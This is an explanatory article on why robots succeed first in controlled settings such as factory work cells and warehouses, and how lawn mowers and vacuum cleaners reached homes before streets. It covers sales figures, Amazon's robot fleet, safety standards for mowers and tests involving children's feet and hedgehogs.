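# Why robots work in controlled environments before streets, shops and homes

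## What is a controlled environment, and where do robots work today?

Robots are programmed machines that move themselves or other objects with some autonomy. For more than sixty years most of the useful ones have worked in factories, and in recent decades they have spread to warehouses, hospitals, lawns and living-room floors. Far fewer work among strangers on streets or in shops, and robots that can do general housework are still rare. Engineers usually explain this pattern by saying that robots succeed first in places people have arranged for them, called controlled or structured environments, and struggle elsewhere. This explanation is probably right in outline, but "controlled" covers several different things, and the sales figures fit the simple version less well than one might expect.

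### The usual argument

*Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, by Deni Ellis Béchard in Scientific American in late 2025, gives a typical version of the argument. It is about general-purpose humanoids, which have a roughly human shape and move on legs or wheels, rather than the millions of robots on factory floors or the tens of millions that people buy each year to vacuum and mow. Béchard argues that humanoids are still missing from the street because building a robot is easier than making it function in the real world. A robot can repeat a dance routine on a flat surface, but outside there are uneven pavements, slippery stairs and people rushing by. Even self-driving cars have an easier job, since homes and construction sites vary far more than highways do. So engineers build robots for "clearly defined spaces" and give each one a single job. For example, the humanoid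 Digit, made by Agility Robotics, carries containers of goods in warehouses.

A robot needs information about the objects, surfaces and people around it in order to act. In a controlled environment, engineers can supply most of that information in advance or make it easy to sense. Elsewhere, the robot must gather it on the spot while the scene changes. Robots still do this badly, so they work first where they need to do it least. People in the field disagree about how soon this will change. Béchard quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote that September that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

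The reasoning is much older than the current wave of humanoids. In *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments*, Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara (2007) asked why robots were "so glorious in the factory, but so incompetent in the home". Their claim was narrower than Béchard's because it was about manipulation, which means altering the world through contact, such as by grasping, pouring, opening or carrying. They knew that robot vacuum cleaners already worked in homes and did not regard that as a counterexample.

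Béchard lists "factories, warehouses, hospitals and sidewalks" as clearly defined spaces, though uneven sidewalks appear a few paragraphs earlier as an example of what defeats robots. Both statements can be true, because whether a place counts as well defined depends partly on the machine and the job. A small wheeled delivery robot that keeps to a mapped route needs little more from a sidewalk than a passable surface and a gap between pedestrians, while a humanoid that must climb steps and handle whatever it finds there needs much more.

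### Controlled, semi-structured, unstructured

In a controlled environment, people have arranged or limited the layout, objects, lighting and access so that a robot encounters few unexpected situations. Kemp and colleagues write that "the world can be adapted to match the capabilities of the robot". The standard example is a welding robot in a car plant, which stands in a work cell set apart by fences, or by sensors that stop the robot when a person enters. Every car body arrives in the same position, and nobody is in the cell while the arm moves.

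An unstructured environment is a place that nobody has arranged for the robot and that changes without notice, such as a busy pavement. Kemp and colleagues list thirteen difficulties of places built for people, including pets, stairs, poor light, cloth and liquids, and one-of-a-kind objects. The robot's creator usually cannot control any of these. The workshop paper *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?* concludes that the robot must keep gathering information as it works, because it cannot rely on complete knowledge of its surroundings, and must check whether its own actions have worked, for example whether the cup is actually in the gripper.

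The word "unstructured" can mislead, because real places have plenty of structure, as the same paper points out. Buildings divide into corridors and rooms, streets meet at intersections, and most mugs have handles. Nobody created this order for robots, but a well-designed robot can use it. The paper also treats control as a matter of degree, which is why engineers need a term for partly controlled places.

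A semi-structured environment has stable general rules but changing details. In a warehouse with people walking through it, for example, the shelves and aisles stay in place while the stock, pallets and staff move. *Unstructured robotics*, a page from the robot software company PickNik, gives the example of a strawberry-picking robot that follows fixed rows but finds the berries in a different place on every plant.

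An "industrial environment" is not the same as a controlled environment. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, a working draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as a workplace "where the public is excluded or restricted from access". The definition depends on who may enter, not on how orderly or predictable the place is, so it includes a cluttered repair yard behind a gate but not a tidy hotel corridor. The draft covers only robots that travel on the ground. ISO's general vocabulary for robots uses the same term to define an industrial robot, but Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) note in *World Robotics 2025* that it doesn't make clear what such an environment is.

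The other term, operational design domain, comes from self-driving vehicles and means the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, mentions limits of geography, weather and time of day. Standardland's dictionary entry *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a set area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers must show that the vehicle is safe within its stated conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control back to a human driver. If they cannot show that it is safe enough, they may have to narrow the conditions.

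Factory engineers control a robot's environment by rearranging it to suit the robot, whereas developers of driverless vehicles leave the roads as they are and keep the vehicles out of most places and conditions. A company can do the same with pavement robots by sending them out only on routes it has mapped and in dry weather. The pavement is still unstructured, but the robots meet only the easier part of it.

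### What "controlled" mixes together

When people call a factory controlled, they may mean that the scene is predictable, that untrained people stay out of it, or that a mistake there does little damage. All three are usually true of a factory, so people don't bother to separate them, but elsewhere one can be true without the others.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's umbrella body, classifies transport robots partly by whether the public is present. Müller and colleagues, who edit its yearbook, describe a grid that separates indoor from outdoor places, and places with "public traffic" from those without. Without public traffic, only trained people may cross the robot's path, and the supplier can count on everyone nearby to know how to behave around it. With public traffic, the robot must cope with visitors who know nothing about it, and must slow or stop in anticipation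 of unsafe behaviour. There is no single answer to whether a harbour yard, which is exposed to weather but closed to the public, is more "controlled" than a restaurant, which has a roof and a level floor but admits the public, including toddlers.

The consequences of an error vary just as independently. A Toyota Research Institute researcher, writing in The Robot Report, imagines a child who paints a "No. 1 DAD!" mug at an art studio. After dinner, the household robot fails to recognise it as a mug and throws it away. The same mistake would hardly matter in a sorting plant, but here the family loses something it cannot replace, even though nobody was in danger.

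| Place | How predictable is the scene? | Are untrained people there? | What might an error cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding cell | Very: same parts, same positions | No | A spoiled part or a stopped line |
| Warehouse aisle | Fairly: fixed shelves, moving stock and staff | Rarely | A dropped box; an injury if a heavy vehicle hits someone |
| Lawn | Fairly: fixed edges, but weather, toys and animals | Sometimes, including children | An uncut patch; a bad wound if a blade reaches a foot |
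| Shop | Partly: fixed shelves, shifting goods and customers | Nearly always in opening hours | Broken goods, a blocked aisle, a customer knocked over |
| Pavement | Hardly | Always | A collision, or a robot stranded in traffic |
| Home | Hardly: every home differs and things move daily | Nearly always | Anything from missed dust to a scalded person |

These entries describe typical cases, and a shop at six in the morning differs from the same shop on a Saturday afternoon. But the welding cell is easy and the pavement hard in every column, so comparing the two cannot show which column matters. Most of the evidence that could tell the reasons apart has to come from the middle of the table and from the home, where the consequences of an error depend almost entirely on the robot's task.

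### Counting the robots

The best available figures are in the IFR's annual reports of September 2026. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. These robots are mostly programmable arms, and the usual argument fits them best.

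People still do much of the work even in factories, the most carefully arranged workplaces, so controlling the surroundings is not enough on its own. In November 2026, IFR put the world average at 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, and the highest national figure, South Korea's, at 1,066.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts industrial, service and medical robots separately. It divides service robots into professional ones, which need a trained operator, and consumer ones, which anyone can use. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. It also reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids, which are those taller than 140 cm.

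Few of those humanoids have ordinary jobs. The federation describes them as intended for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment, but its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data for AI. Carmakers, among the keenest early buyers, were still running small trials, Bieller said, usually with fewer than ten humanoids and always with fewer than a hundred. The 7,000 figure, which excludes consumer and military models, is better read as an upper limit on the number of humanoids doing productive commercial and professional work than as a count of them.

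The federation bases its service figures on a sample of 238 suppliers, does not scale them up to the whole industry, and strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. The previous report gave 20.1 million consumer robots for 2024, and comparing that with the newer total would suggest that sales rose by 70%, whereas the federation's own growth figure is 37%. The statistics also leave out driverless taxis, one of the most prominent kinds of machine working among strangers on public streets, because the federation assigns them to the car industry.

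Sales of professional service robots mostly support the usual argument that robots work in controlled environments first. The trade release *Sales of mobile robots in intralogistics are increasing worldwide* (2025) reports that about 81,800 of the 102,900 transport and logistics robots sold in 2024 were for moving materials in and around factories and warehouses. Indoor places without public traffic were the most important class, with a 71% share in 2023, according to a release carried by Business Wire. But hospitality robots came second in 2024, with more than 42,000 sold, according to IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom*. Most of them give directions, display information or let a distant person appear on a screen in shops, shopping malls and hotel lobbies. The robots that sell in large numbers for public places mostly roll around and talk, and have little need to handle objects.

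Suppliers sold nearly seven times as many consumer robots in 2025 as there are robots in use in all the world's factories. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) attributes 97% of consumer sales in 2024 to domestic tasks, chiefly machines that clean floors or mow lawns. These counts don't measure the work done, since a vacuum cleaner counts the same as a two-tonne welding arm. But homes are the most common place where robots have managed to operate, even though nobody arranged homes for them and homes sit near the bottom of the table above.

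According to the same summary, suppliers in the sample sold 536 robots for care at home in 2024, such as robotic wheelchairs and arms that help a disabled person eat. That is about one for every 36,000 domestic robots. The true number is surely higher, since the sample covers only some suppliers and the federation classes care robots that need a trained user as medical. But the count would have to be thousands of times too low for care robot sales to approach those of domestic robots. The federation attributes the low sales to care robots having to adapt to "more unstructured environments" and meet higher demands for safety and reliability.

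Robot vacuum cleaners and robots that help people eat work in the same houses, but the vacuum cleaner's job involves less of the house. It needs a floor, and floors are flat and much alike from one home to the next. If it misses a corner, it can try again tomorrow. A robot that helps somebody eat has to deal with a moving face, a spoon, soft food and a person who may cough at the wrong moment. "Home" and "factory" are therefore too broad as labels. The explanation works better when it considers the part of a place that a task depends on and what happens when the robot gets that part wrong.

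This version is harder to refute, but that is partly a weakness, because anyone can see a robot succeed somewhere and then conclude that the place must have been predictable enough. A fair test requires assessing the scene, the people and the consequences of errors before counting the robots there.

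## How do factories and warehouses make a robot's job easier?

A factory robot's job is easier mainly because engineers do much of the work in advance. They decide where each part will be, what order the steps will follow and who may come near, and they build a work cell that maintains those conditions.

The first industrial robot, the Unimate arm, began work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it unloaded metal castings from a press. It had no real software and, according to a survey of the robot industry by the investment publisher Colossus, needed no programming language. The arm couldn't look for a casting, but it didn't need to, because the press left each one in the same place.

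### Inside a work cell

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a steel panel and put it where another arm will weld it. Six numbers describe the panel's position and orientation, three for each. In a work cell, a fixture, which is a frame with pins and clamps, lets the panel rest in only one way, so the six numbers are the same for every panel. An engineer guides the arm to the right spot once and stores its joint angles, and the arm returns to them thousands of times. This suits industrial arms because they are usually better at returning to a stored position than at reaching one they have just calculated.

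Without the fixture, the robot would need a camera or another sensor to find the panel, and software to tell it apart from the one underneath. It would then have to estimate all six numbers, choose where to grip, and plan a path that misses the stand. An error of one degree in the estimated angle would put the far end of a metre-long panel about 17 millimetres out of place, which is far too much for most welds.

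Constant lighting matters if the cell uses cameras, because a shadow or a patch of sunlight can make the same panel look quite different. With fixed lamps, fairly simple software can compare each image with a stored one. Outside the cell, the software has to recognise the panel in any light. Bolting the arm to a concrete floor also keeps it the same distance from its fixture. A robot on wheels has to work out where it is before it can work out where to reach, and any mistake in the first calculation carries over into the second.

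The order of work is fixed too. When a controller signals that the press is open or that the previous part is gone, the arm runs the next movement in its program. A household robot asked to clear the table, by contrast, has to decide which plates people have finished with, what to move first, whether to take a half-full glass, and when the job is done.

Fences keep out people, who are the hardest thing for a robot to predict. A robot without a fence has to detect people, including someone half hidden behind a pallet, estimate where they are going, and move slowly enough to stop in time. With a fence, a switch stops the arm if the gate opens, so the arm can swing a heavy load at full speed without being able to recognise a person.

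Trained staff stay out of the robot's way and handle problems its designers didn't anticipate. When a part jams, a technician stops the cell, clears the jam and restarts it. A robot that completes one cycle a minute and fails once in a thousand cycles needs help about every 17 hours, which is a minor nuisance in a plant with a technician on every shift. A home has no technician, so a household robot must recover by itself or depend on someone who never agreed to look after it.

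These measures also reinforce one another. A fence protects people from injury and stops them from nudging the fixture, leaving a trolley in the way or casting a shadow over the camera. Removing the fence therefore makes several of the robot's problems harder, which helps explain why engineers have relaxed these controls slowly.

### From fences to shared aisles

The simplest way to let a robot travel is to mark the floor. A vehicle can find its position by reading a coded sticker beneath it, so it doesn't have to recognise the building. But someone has to lay the markers and keep them clean, and a vehicle that can follow only marked lines may have to wait when something blocks its line.

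Mobile robots can navigate without markers if they map the building. The robot records the walls, pillars and racks with a laser scanner or cameras, and later compares what it senses with that map to estimate its position. It can then plan a route around an obstacle. This works best where the main features stay in place. Colossus lists good lighting, standard aisle widths and one-way aisles among the things that help warehouse robots avoid collisions.

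Sharing those aisles with workers is harder still. The robot has to notice people, leave them room and move in ways they can anticipate. The warehouse still helps, though, because the people are employees. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper bring together five small studies they carried out at Amazon. They argue that, unlike people on a pavement, warehouse workers share training, a goal and usually a knowledge of the building.

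One of the two worked a shift moving carts to see how this worked in practice. Many walkways were only 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide, nearly the width of a cart, so passing took cooperation. Workers with nothing to push made way for those with a load. People could guess where a colleague was heading from what the colleague was pulling, since full pallets went towards the loading doors and empty pallet jacks went back to the centre. Employees were supposed to call out and signal at intersections, but rarely did. The workplace therefore has plenty of order that a robot could use, but much of it is knowledge the workers share and nobody had written down for the robot.

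### Amazon's fleet

Amazon uses robots at most of these levels of control, often in the same building. It began in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, whose robots moved shelves around warehouses. In June 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its robot network covered more than 300 facilities. By June 2026 the total was over a million, across nine types, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. These are Amazon's own figures, and they count robots it has "developed, produced and deployed" over the years, so fewer may be in use now.

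Hercules and Titan, the Amazon robots that most resemble the Kiva machines, still work in areas that only authorised specialists may enter and that are typically fenced. Hercules, a low drive unit, lifts up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kilograms), and Titan lifts twice as much. They carry shelving units or stacks of containers to employees, who pick out the items for each order. Both robots navigate using codes on the floor.

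This arrangement simplifies the work in two ways. First, the drive unit only moves standard shelves, while a person does the awkward part of finding and gripping one item among many. Second, almost everything that moves on the floor is a robot, so central software can plan the traffic, which would be much harder if hundreds of people also chose their own routes. Amazon says that DeepFleet, an AI model it introduced in 2025 to coordinate the robots, will cut their travel time by 10%. In addition to the fence, Amazon uses a forward-facing 3D camera on Hercules to distinguish people from shelves and other robots.

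Amazon limits which goods its robot arms handle. Its Vulcan robot, which has a sense of touch, comes in one version for picking items and another for stowing them. According to FreightWaves, the picking version takes items of up to five pounds and 14 inches, while the stowing version takes items of up to eight pounds, but nothing that can roll. If the stowing robot identifies something it can't move, it can request help from a human partner. Amazon has therefore controlled the robot's task as well as its surroundings, much as the developer of a driverless car might exclude driving in snow.

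The main exception to the barriers is Proteus, a flat vehicle that Amazon introduced in 2022. It slides under carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms and moves them among workers. Amazon said in June 2026 that the current model was working at 25 of its US centres, and only in dock areas, where goods leave the building. That was roughly one in twelve of Amazon's facilities. A new version that can work throughout a site was still in laboratory pilots, and the company planned to bring it to Europe in the first half of 2027.

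The early trials suggest why this took time. Fraune and Knepper describe a test in which up to six Proteus robots worked in two aisles, with two chaperones near each robot to stop it if it did something unexpected. Even in a building with a roof, a level floor and trained staff, the robots sometimes mistook reflections on the floor for objects, and their safety features made them slow down or stop.

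Even when a company controls the building and designs the robots, a system may not last. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By February 2026, Amazon had stopped using it in its operations. The company said it would keep using the underlying technology but gave no reason for the change.

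### Humanoids in the same places

The best-known humanoid deployments have followed the same pattern. Figure, a Californian company, ran its Figure 02 robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for most of 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a welding fixture, and ordinary industrial arms then welded them. By Figure's own count, the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, and the parts went into about 30,000 cars. Figure gave a target of zero shifts' worth of human help, but did not report how often a person had to step in, so it is hard to say how independent the robot was.

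Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic containers for goods) at a site in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Digit worked inside a cell apart from people, mostly moving totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor. The total averages around 200 totes a day since GXO's commercial contract began in mid-2024, which is a modest rate for a warehouse.

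These two cases only partly support the argument, often made by supporters of humanoids, that a robot with a human shape can fit into buildings designed for people. The robots did fit into existing sites, but even with legs and hands they still needed a controlled workspace. Engineers had already made their jobs regular, with standard containers or a fixture ready for each part.

### What control costs

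Fixtures, fences, controllers and programming add to the cost of using a robot. The International Federation of Robotics estimated that customers spent about $16 billion on industrial robots in 2017, but about $48 billion once software, peripheral equipment and systems engineering were included. On that estimate, customers spent roughly two dollars making robots useful for every dollar they spent on the robots themselves. This is a rough industry average from some years ago, and the ratio for any single installation may be very different.

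The cost per part depends on how long the work stays the same. Suppose a complete robot cell costs $150,000. If it handles a million identical parts, it adds 15 cents to the cost of each. If the product changes after 10,000 parts and the fixtures and programs can't be reused for the next one, it adds $15. Tightly controlled cells therefore suit car plants, but a small workshop that makes something different each week may do better with a person.

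Warehouse operators make a similar calculation when they alter a building. Fraune and Knepper write that most companies consider only projects that pay for themselves within three years. Rodney Brooks, who sold the Roomba vacuum cleaner at iRobot and now works on warehouse robots at Robust AI, writes in *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots* that changing the infrastructure "eases robot success but kills ROI" (the customer's return on investment).

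People have suggested to Robust AI that it ask for rubber floors, wireless charging under the floor, radio or laser beacons, codes on every pillar, special lighting, or separate floors for forklifts and robots. Brooks accepts that such changes would make the robots easier to deploy, but he says the building work delays the start and may shut part of the site. The customer also pays for the work, directly or indirectly, which lowers the return. The extra cost and delay make the customer less likely to buy. The Roomba avoided these problems because it needed only an ordinary electrical socket.

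Amazon put codes on its floors and fences around them, but it makes and uses its own robots, and it can spread the design work over hundreds of sites and plan new buildings around the machines. Brooks is advising companies that sell robots to somebody else, who already has a building and wants to keep it running. He has a commercial interest in this advice, because Robust AI sells robots that need no changes to the building, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest. It explains why controlled environments are common where one owner runs a large, steady operation, and why a supplier can't simply demand one from every shop or hotel.

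More hopefully, he points out that people keep improving buildings for their own reasons, and robots benefit. Handheld barcode scanners brought Wi-Fi into warehouses. Workers who push carts need good enough light and floors without rubbish, steep slopes or high lips. Hospitals and hotels once had to install Wi-Fi specially for robots, but now staff, patients and guests expect it anyway. Colossus adds that the wide doorways and lifts that make a building accessible to disabled people also give robots room to manoeuvre.

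This help has limits. Nobody chose those floors with a robot's sensors in mind, and the shiny surfaces that confused Amazon's robots presumably didn't bother people on foot. Infrastructure for people tends to help a robot move about and stay connected, but it does much less for a robot that has to handle things, because people have little need for every object to be in exactly the same place.

### The case for semi-structured places

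Partly controlled places are the obvious market for robots if full control is expensive and the open street is too hard. Melonee Wise, who then ran the warehouse robot company Fetch Robotics, made this case in *Melonee Wise*, an interview with Vieira (2017). Wise expected much of the growth in robotics over the next 25 years to come from semi-structured places such as warehouses, hotels, hospitals and homes for the elderly. Private homes and self-driving cars would take much longer.

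Wise reasoned that places such as warehouses and hotels share rules. Warehouses all have shelves and pallets, and a person who knows one hotel roughly knows what to expect in another. An engineer can therefore tell a robot what a guest room, corridor or lobby is and how to behave in each, then reuse most of that knowledge at the next site. This spreads the cost of engineering over many buildings, none of which has to be rebuilt. Private homes differ too much for that. Wise contrasted Western houses with Japanese ones, where walls may slide and beds fold away.

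Fetch also gave its robots an easy share of the work. People picked the goods and loaded them onto a robot, which carried them to the packing area. Wise said that pickers spent up to half their day walking and that customers reported picking 30 to 50% more items an hour. Those figures come from a company selling the robots, but it makes sense to have robots do the carrying and people do the grasping, and Amazon divides the work in a similar way.

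Wise's forecast has held up best in warehouses and less well in hospitals. Colossus describes hospitals as structured too, with wide corridors, steady lighting and routine deliveries, yet delivery robots have struggled there for more than thirty years. HelpMate, a robot about the size of a refrigerator that carried linen and meals, got its first paying customer in 1991. Its maker had about 100 robots and $4.5 million in revenue when it went public in 1997. Three years later another company bought it, and the product was discontinued. Several firms have since sold robots of much the same form, but none has come into wide use.

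Colossus attributes this to the unpredictability of hospitals. A robot there has to get out of the way in an emergency, cope with blocked corridors and crowded lifts, and avoid people who interfere with it for fun. The rooms may be as standard as Wise said, but hospitals are open to the public, and managers can train only their employees.

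## Why did robots reach lawns and living-room floors before streets?

Melonee Wise expected robots to reach private homes long after warehouses, hotels and hospitals. That still looks right for most household jobs, but two kinds of robot had already been working in homes for years when she made that prediction. Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of garden machinery, launched a robot lawn mower in 1995, and iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner followed in 2002. Both did their jobs without being able to recognise a chair or a flower bed.

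### Finding the edge of the lawn

For many years, robot mowers were kept on the lawn by a wire that the owner pegged down or buried around its edge. The wire carries a weak electrical signal, and coils in the mower pick up the magnetic field around it. The field points one way inside the loop and the opposite way outside, so the mower can detect that it has crossed the wire and turn back. It doesn't need a map or have to work out its position.

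A lawn with a wire has therefore been slightly adapted for the robot. The wire serves much the same purpose as the codes on Amazon's warehouse floors. *Edge Coverage Path Planning for Robot Mowing* (2022) describes laying it as time-consuming and boring.

Satellite positioning can replace a mower's boundary wire, but an ordinary receiver is too inaccurate. *AI for Green Spaces* (2026), a paper about a robot that collects litter in parks, puts such a receiver's accuracy at 4.9 metres in the best conditions, so a mower relying on one could leave the lawn. A base station, which is a second receiver at a known spot, reduces the error. It compares its satellite position with its true one and sends the robot a correction, which brings the accuracy to about a centimetre.

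The litter robot received a position only once a second. A mower travelling at 39 metres a minute would cover 65 centimetres in that time, so it needs another way to track its position between readings, such as a gyroscope or a count of its wheel turns. Buildings can also block or reflect the satellite signals, as *Visual navigation for airborne control of ground robots from tethered platform* (2018) points out, and most lawns are next to a house.

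Cameras help where satellite positioning fails, because software can look for the edge between grass and paving or soil. Researchers have also tried shining a line of infrared light on the ground to find the edge, and measuring grass height to tell cut grass from uncut. By 2025 a combination of satellites, cameras and lasers meant that many mowers no longer needed a boundary wire, according to *Robot mower tested* (2025), a test in the German DIY magazine selbst ist der Mann.

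### Covering the grass

Mowers that rely on a boundary wire usually drive at random. They go straight until they meet the wire or an obstacle, then turn by some angle and continue. If the passes fall independently of one another, a mower that has driven far enough to cut the whole lawn once without overlap will have missed about 37% of it. After three times that distance, it will have missed about 5%. But the mower runs several times a week, so it will probably cut on Wednesday what it missed on Monday, and two days' growth is hard to see. A mower that can track its position can drive in rows instead, which saves time and battery.

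Almost all the robot mowers in an April 2024 test by the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest (2024) could manage a small, even lawn without obstacles, but many failed on uneven ground, around beds or trees, or in narrow sections. A mower that gets stuck usually switches itself off, and its owner loses a few minutes freeing it.

### Bumps, lifts and the blade

Most robot mowers have detected obstacles by running into them. Some have an outer cover that shifts on contact and triggers a sensor. Others monitor the current in the wheel motors, which rises when the mower pushes against something that won't move. The mower then backs off and turns.

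This is acceptable only because the machine is light and slow. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) lists top speeds of 21 to 39 metres a minute for Husqvarna's models, using figures from the company. Even the fastest moves at less than half normal walking pace.

The blade is the dangerous part, and much of the European safety standard for battery-powered robot mowers is about stopping it or keeping feet away from it. These are the main requirements in CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), an amendment by the European committee for electrical standards:

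| Event | What the mower must do |
|---|---|
| It hits something | Stop its wheels before the blades reach the point of contact, then move away in another direction. If it is still touching the object after 3 seconds, the blades must stop |
| Someone lifts or tilts it | Stop the blades within 2 seconds, and keep them still while it tries to free itself |
| It reaches the boundary | Cross by no more than its own length |
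| It loses the boundary signal | Travel no more than 1 metre and stop the blades within 5 seconds |
| Someone presses the stop button | Stop all moving parts, and restart only after two separate actions, a code or a series of key presses |

The mower's energy on impact must not exceed 5 joules, the kinetic energy of a 10-kilogram machine moving at one metre per second. It may push with up to 260 newtons for the first half second and up to 130 newtons after that. If the electronics develop a fault, the limits for a lost boundary signal may double, but a person then has to restart the blades.

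A blade can injure a foot in the two seconds it may keep spinning, so the cover also has to keep feet out. Testers push a foot-shaped probe against the mower from all sides with a force of up to 20 newtons, and the probe must not enter the path of the blades. CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2020), an earlier amendment, added a probe for a kneeling child's foot, which testers use while the mower is running.

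The British committee voted against the original version of the standard because it thought the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates was too large, according to the foreword to BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015).

### Robot vacuum cleaners

Indoors, walls confine a robot vacuum as a boundary wire confines a robot lawnmower. Sensors on the underside detect the drop at the top of a staircase, and a bumper detects furniture. Early Roombas covered the floor with a mix of spirals, runs along the walls and random bounces. Many newer robot vacuums build a map with a laser or camera, clean in rows, and let the owner mark areas to avoid.

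Brooks had a rule that nobody in the company could say "the customer/end-user can just …". Owners do help, though, by picking up socks and charging cables before the robot starts. This tidying does a little of what a fixture does in a factory, but the robot can still do most of its job if owners forget.

### Tasks that forgive errors

Mowing and vacuuming share features that make up for a poorly controlled setting. The area has a clear boundary, the work is one repeated motion, and the machine is low, light and slow. Nobody has to be there while it works, and a missed patch doesn't matter if the robot comes back the next day.

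Clearing the table in the same house has almost none of these features. If there are 30 things on the table and a robot handles each one correctly 99% of the time, it will clear the whole table without a mistake only about 74% of the time. Roughly one meal in four will end with something broken, spilled or wrongly thrown away. A mower that missed 1% of the grass would be excellent, but a table-clearing robot can't mend a broken glass by trying again.

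A mower is also easy to make safe when something goes wrong. Jack Morrison, the head of the mower company Scythe Robotics, makes this point in *3 tips to developing outdoor robots for unstructured environments* (Morrison, 2021). If the software is unsure, the mower can brake and stop its blades, whereas a sudden stop on a road can itself be dangerous. Switching off also doesn't help a robot that is holding a full glass over somebody's lap. This probably matters as much as the fixed edge in explaining why mowers came before driverless cars, because a machine that can always stop safely doesn't have to understand everything around it.

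A robot mower can miss some grass and still do its job, but it can injure someone if it fails to detect a foot. The same mistake is much less dangerous with a robot vacuum, so a mower depends more on people keeping their distance.

### Feet and fingers

Consumer organisations use dummy limbs to test the safety of robot mowers. In 2018 Stiftung Warentest tried eight mowers. All of them detected a standing child, but two drove over the dummy feet of a crawling child, The Star (2018) reported. The European standard had no kneeling-child test at the time.

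Later results were better but still mixed. *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022) reports that in 2022 three models mowed well enough to earn a "good" but lost marks over the risk to children and small animals. Two years later seven of eight models passed the European test for children's feet, but Stiftung Warentest applied stricter criteria of its own and rated none of them "good", according to *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024). In the German DIY magazine's 2025 test, one of eight mowers failed because of safety problems. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand testing organisation, also puts a fake foot in front of each mower and penalises any that keeps moving and cutting.

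These tests show how a mower can injure a foot, but not how often this happens. *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* reports that lawn mowers injure about 10,000 children a year in the United States, and that 5% of them lose a body part. A robot could well be safer than a ride-on mower whose driver reverses without looking, but checking this would require a similar count for robot mowers and the number of hours they run, and neither seems to be available.

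### Hedgehogs and night bans

A family can keep its children indoors while the mower runs, but it can't keep hedgehogs off the lawn. Hedgehogs feed at night, often on lawns, and curl up when threatened instead of running away.

Rasmussen and colleagues drove 18 mower models at dead hedgehogs of four sizes, each in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. No mower, including those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, detected a hedgehog without touching it. None detected the smallest juveniles at all, though most of these were low enough to pass under the blades. In the remaining tests, fixed blades cut the animal in 27 of 50 cases. Pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, did so in 18 of 130.

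Results varied widely by model. In tests with dead hedgehogs, one Gardena mower cut none in ten tests, while a Honda mower cut them in eight of nine, even though it had pivoting blades. A live hedgehog might run away or curl up more tightly, so these rates may be too high. They may also be too low, because the tests took place in daylight on flat, well-trimmed lawns.

Figures from the wild are less certain. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion that Green members put to the German parliament in May 2026, cites a research institute's count of 370 hedgehogs with cuts between June 2022 and September 2023, of which 47% died. The motion attributes the injuries to mowers, but garden trimmers and dogs also injure hedgehogs, and many hurt animals hide and are never counted. It also mentions a 2025 test in which five mower models failed to avoid hedgehogs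 reliably, and newer tests in which models did much better, particularly those that combine cameras with lasers.

Local authorities have restricted night mowing without waiting for the technology. Cologne, Leipzig, Mainz, Göttingen and Munich had done so by the time of the motion. A ban in the Regensburg district took effect on 23 May 2026, according to Regensburger Nachrichten's *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter* (2026), and the Kassel district announced one in July, according to ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026). In effect, these authorities are setting part of the mower's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may work, which the manufacturer normally sets.

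Councils can hardly check thousands of private gardens after dark, so Ebner and colleagues want manufacturers to block night mowing in software from 2027, with exceptions for sports clubs. Their proposal is not law. In June the environment committee of the Bavarian parliament recommended rejecting a motion for a nationwide night ban, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Bundesweites Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter* (2026).

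### Heavy mowers in public places

Scythe Robotics, in Colorado, makes a large electric mower for landscaping companies. Its task is still to cut grass inside a boundary, and a missed strip still does little harm. But the machine is much bigger, and on land open to the public, its operator can't tell everyone to stay indoors.

A heavy mower cannot safely find obstacles by bumping into them. To stay within the household limit of 5 joules, a 500-kilogram mower could move no faster than 14 centimetres a second. At a useful speed, it has to detect people before it touches them, so it relies on sensors for the safety that a garden mower gets from its low weight.

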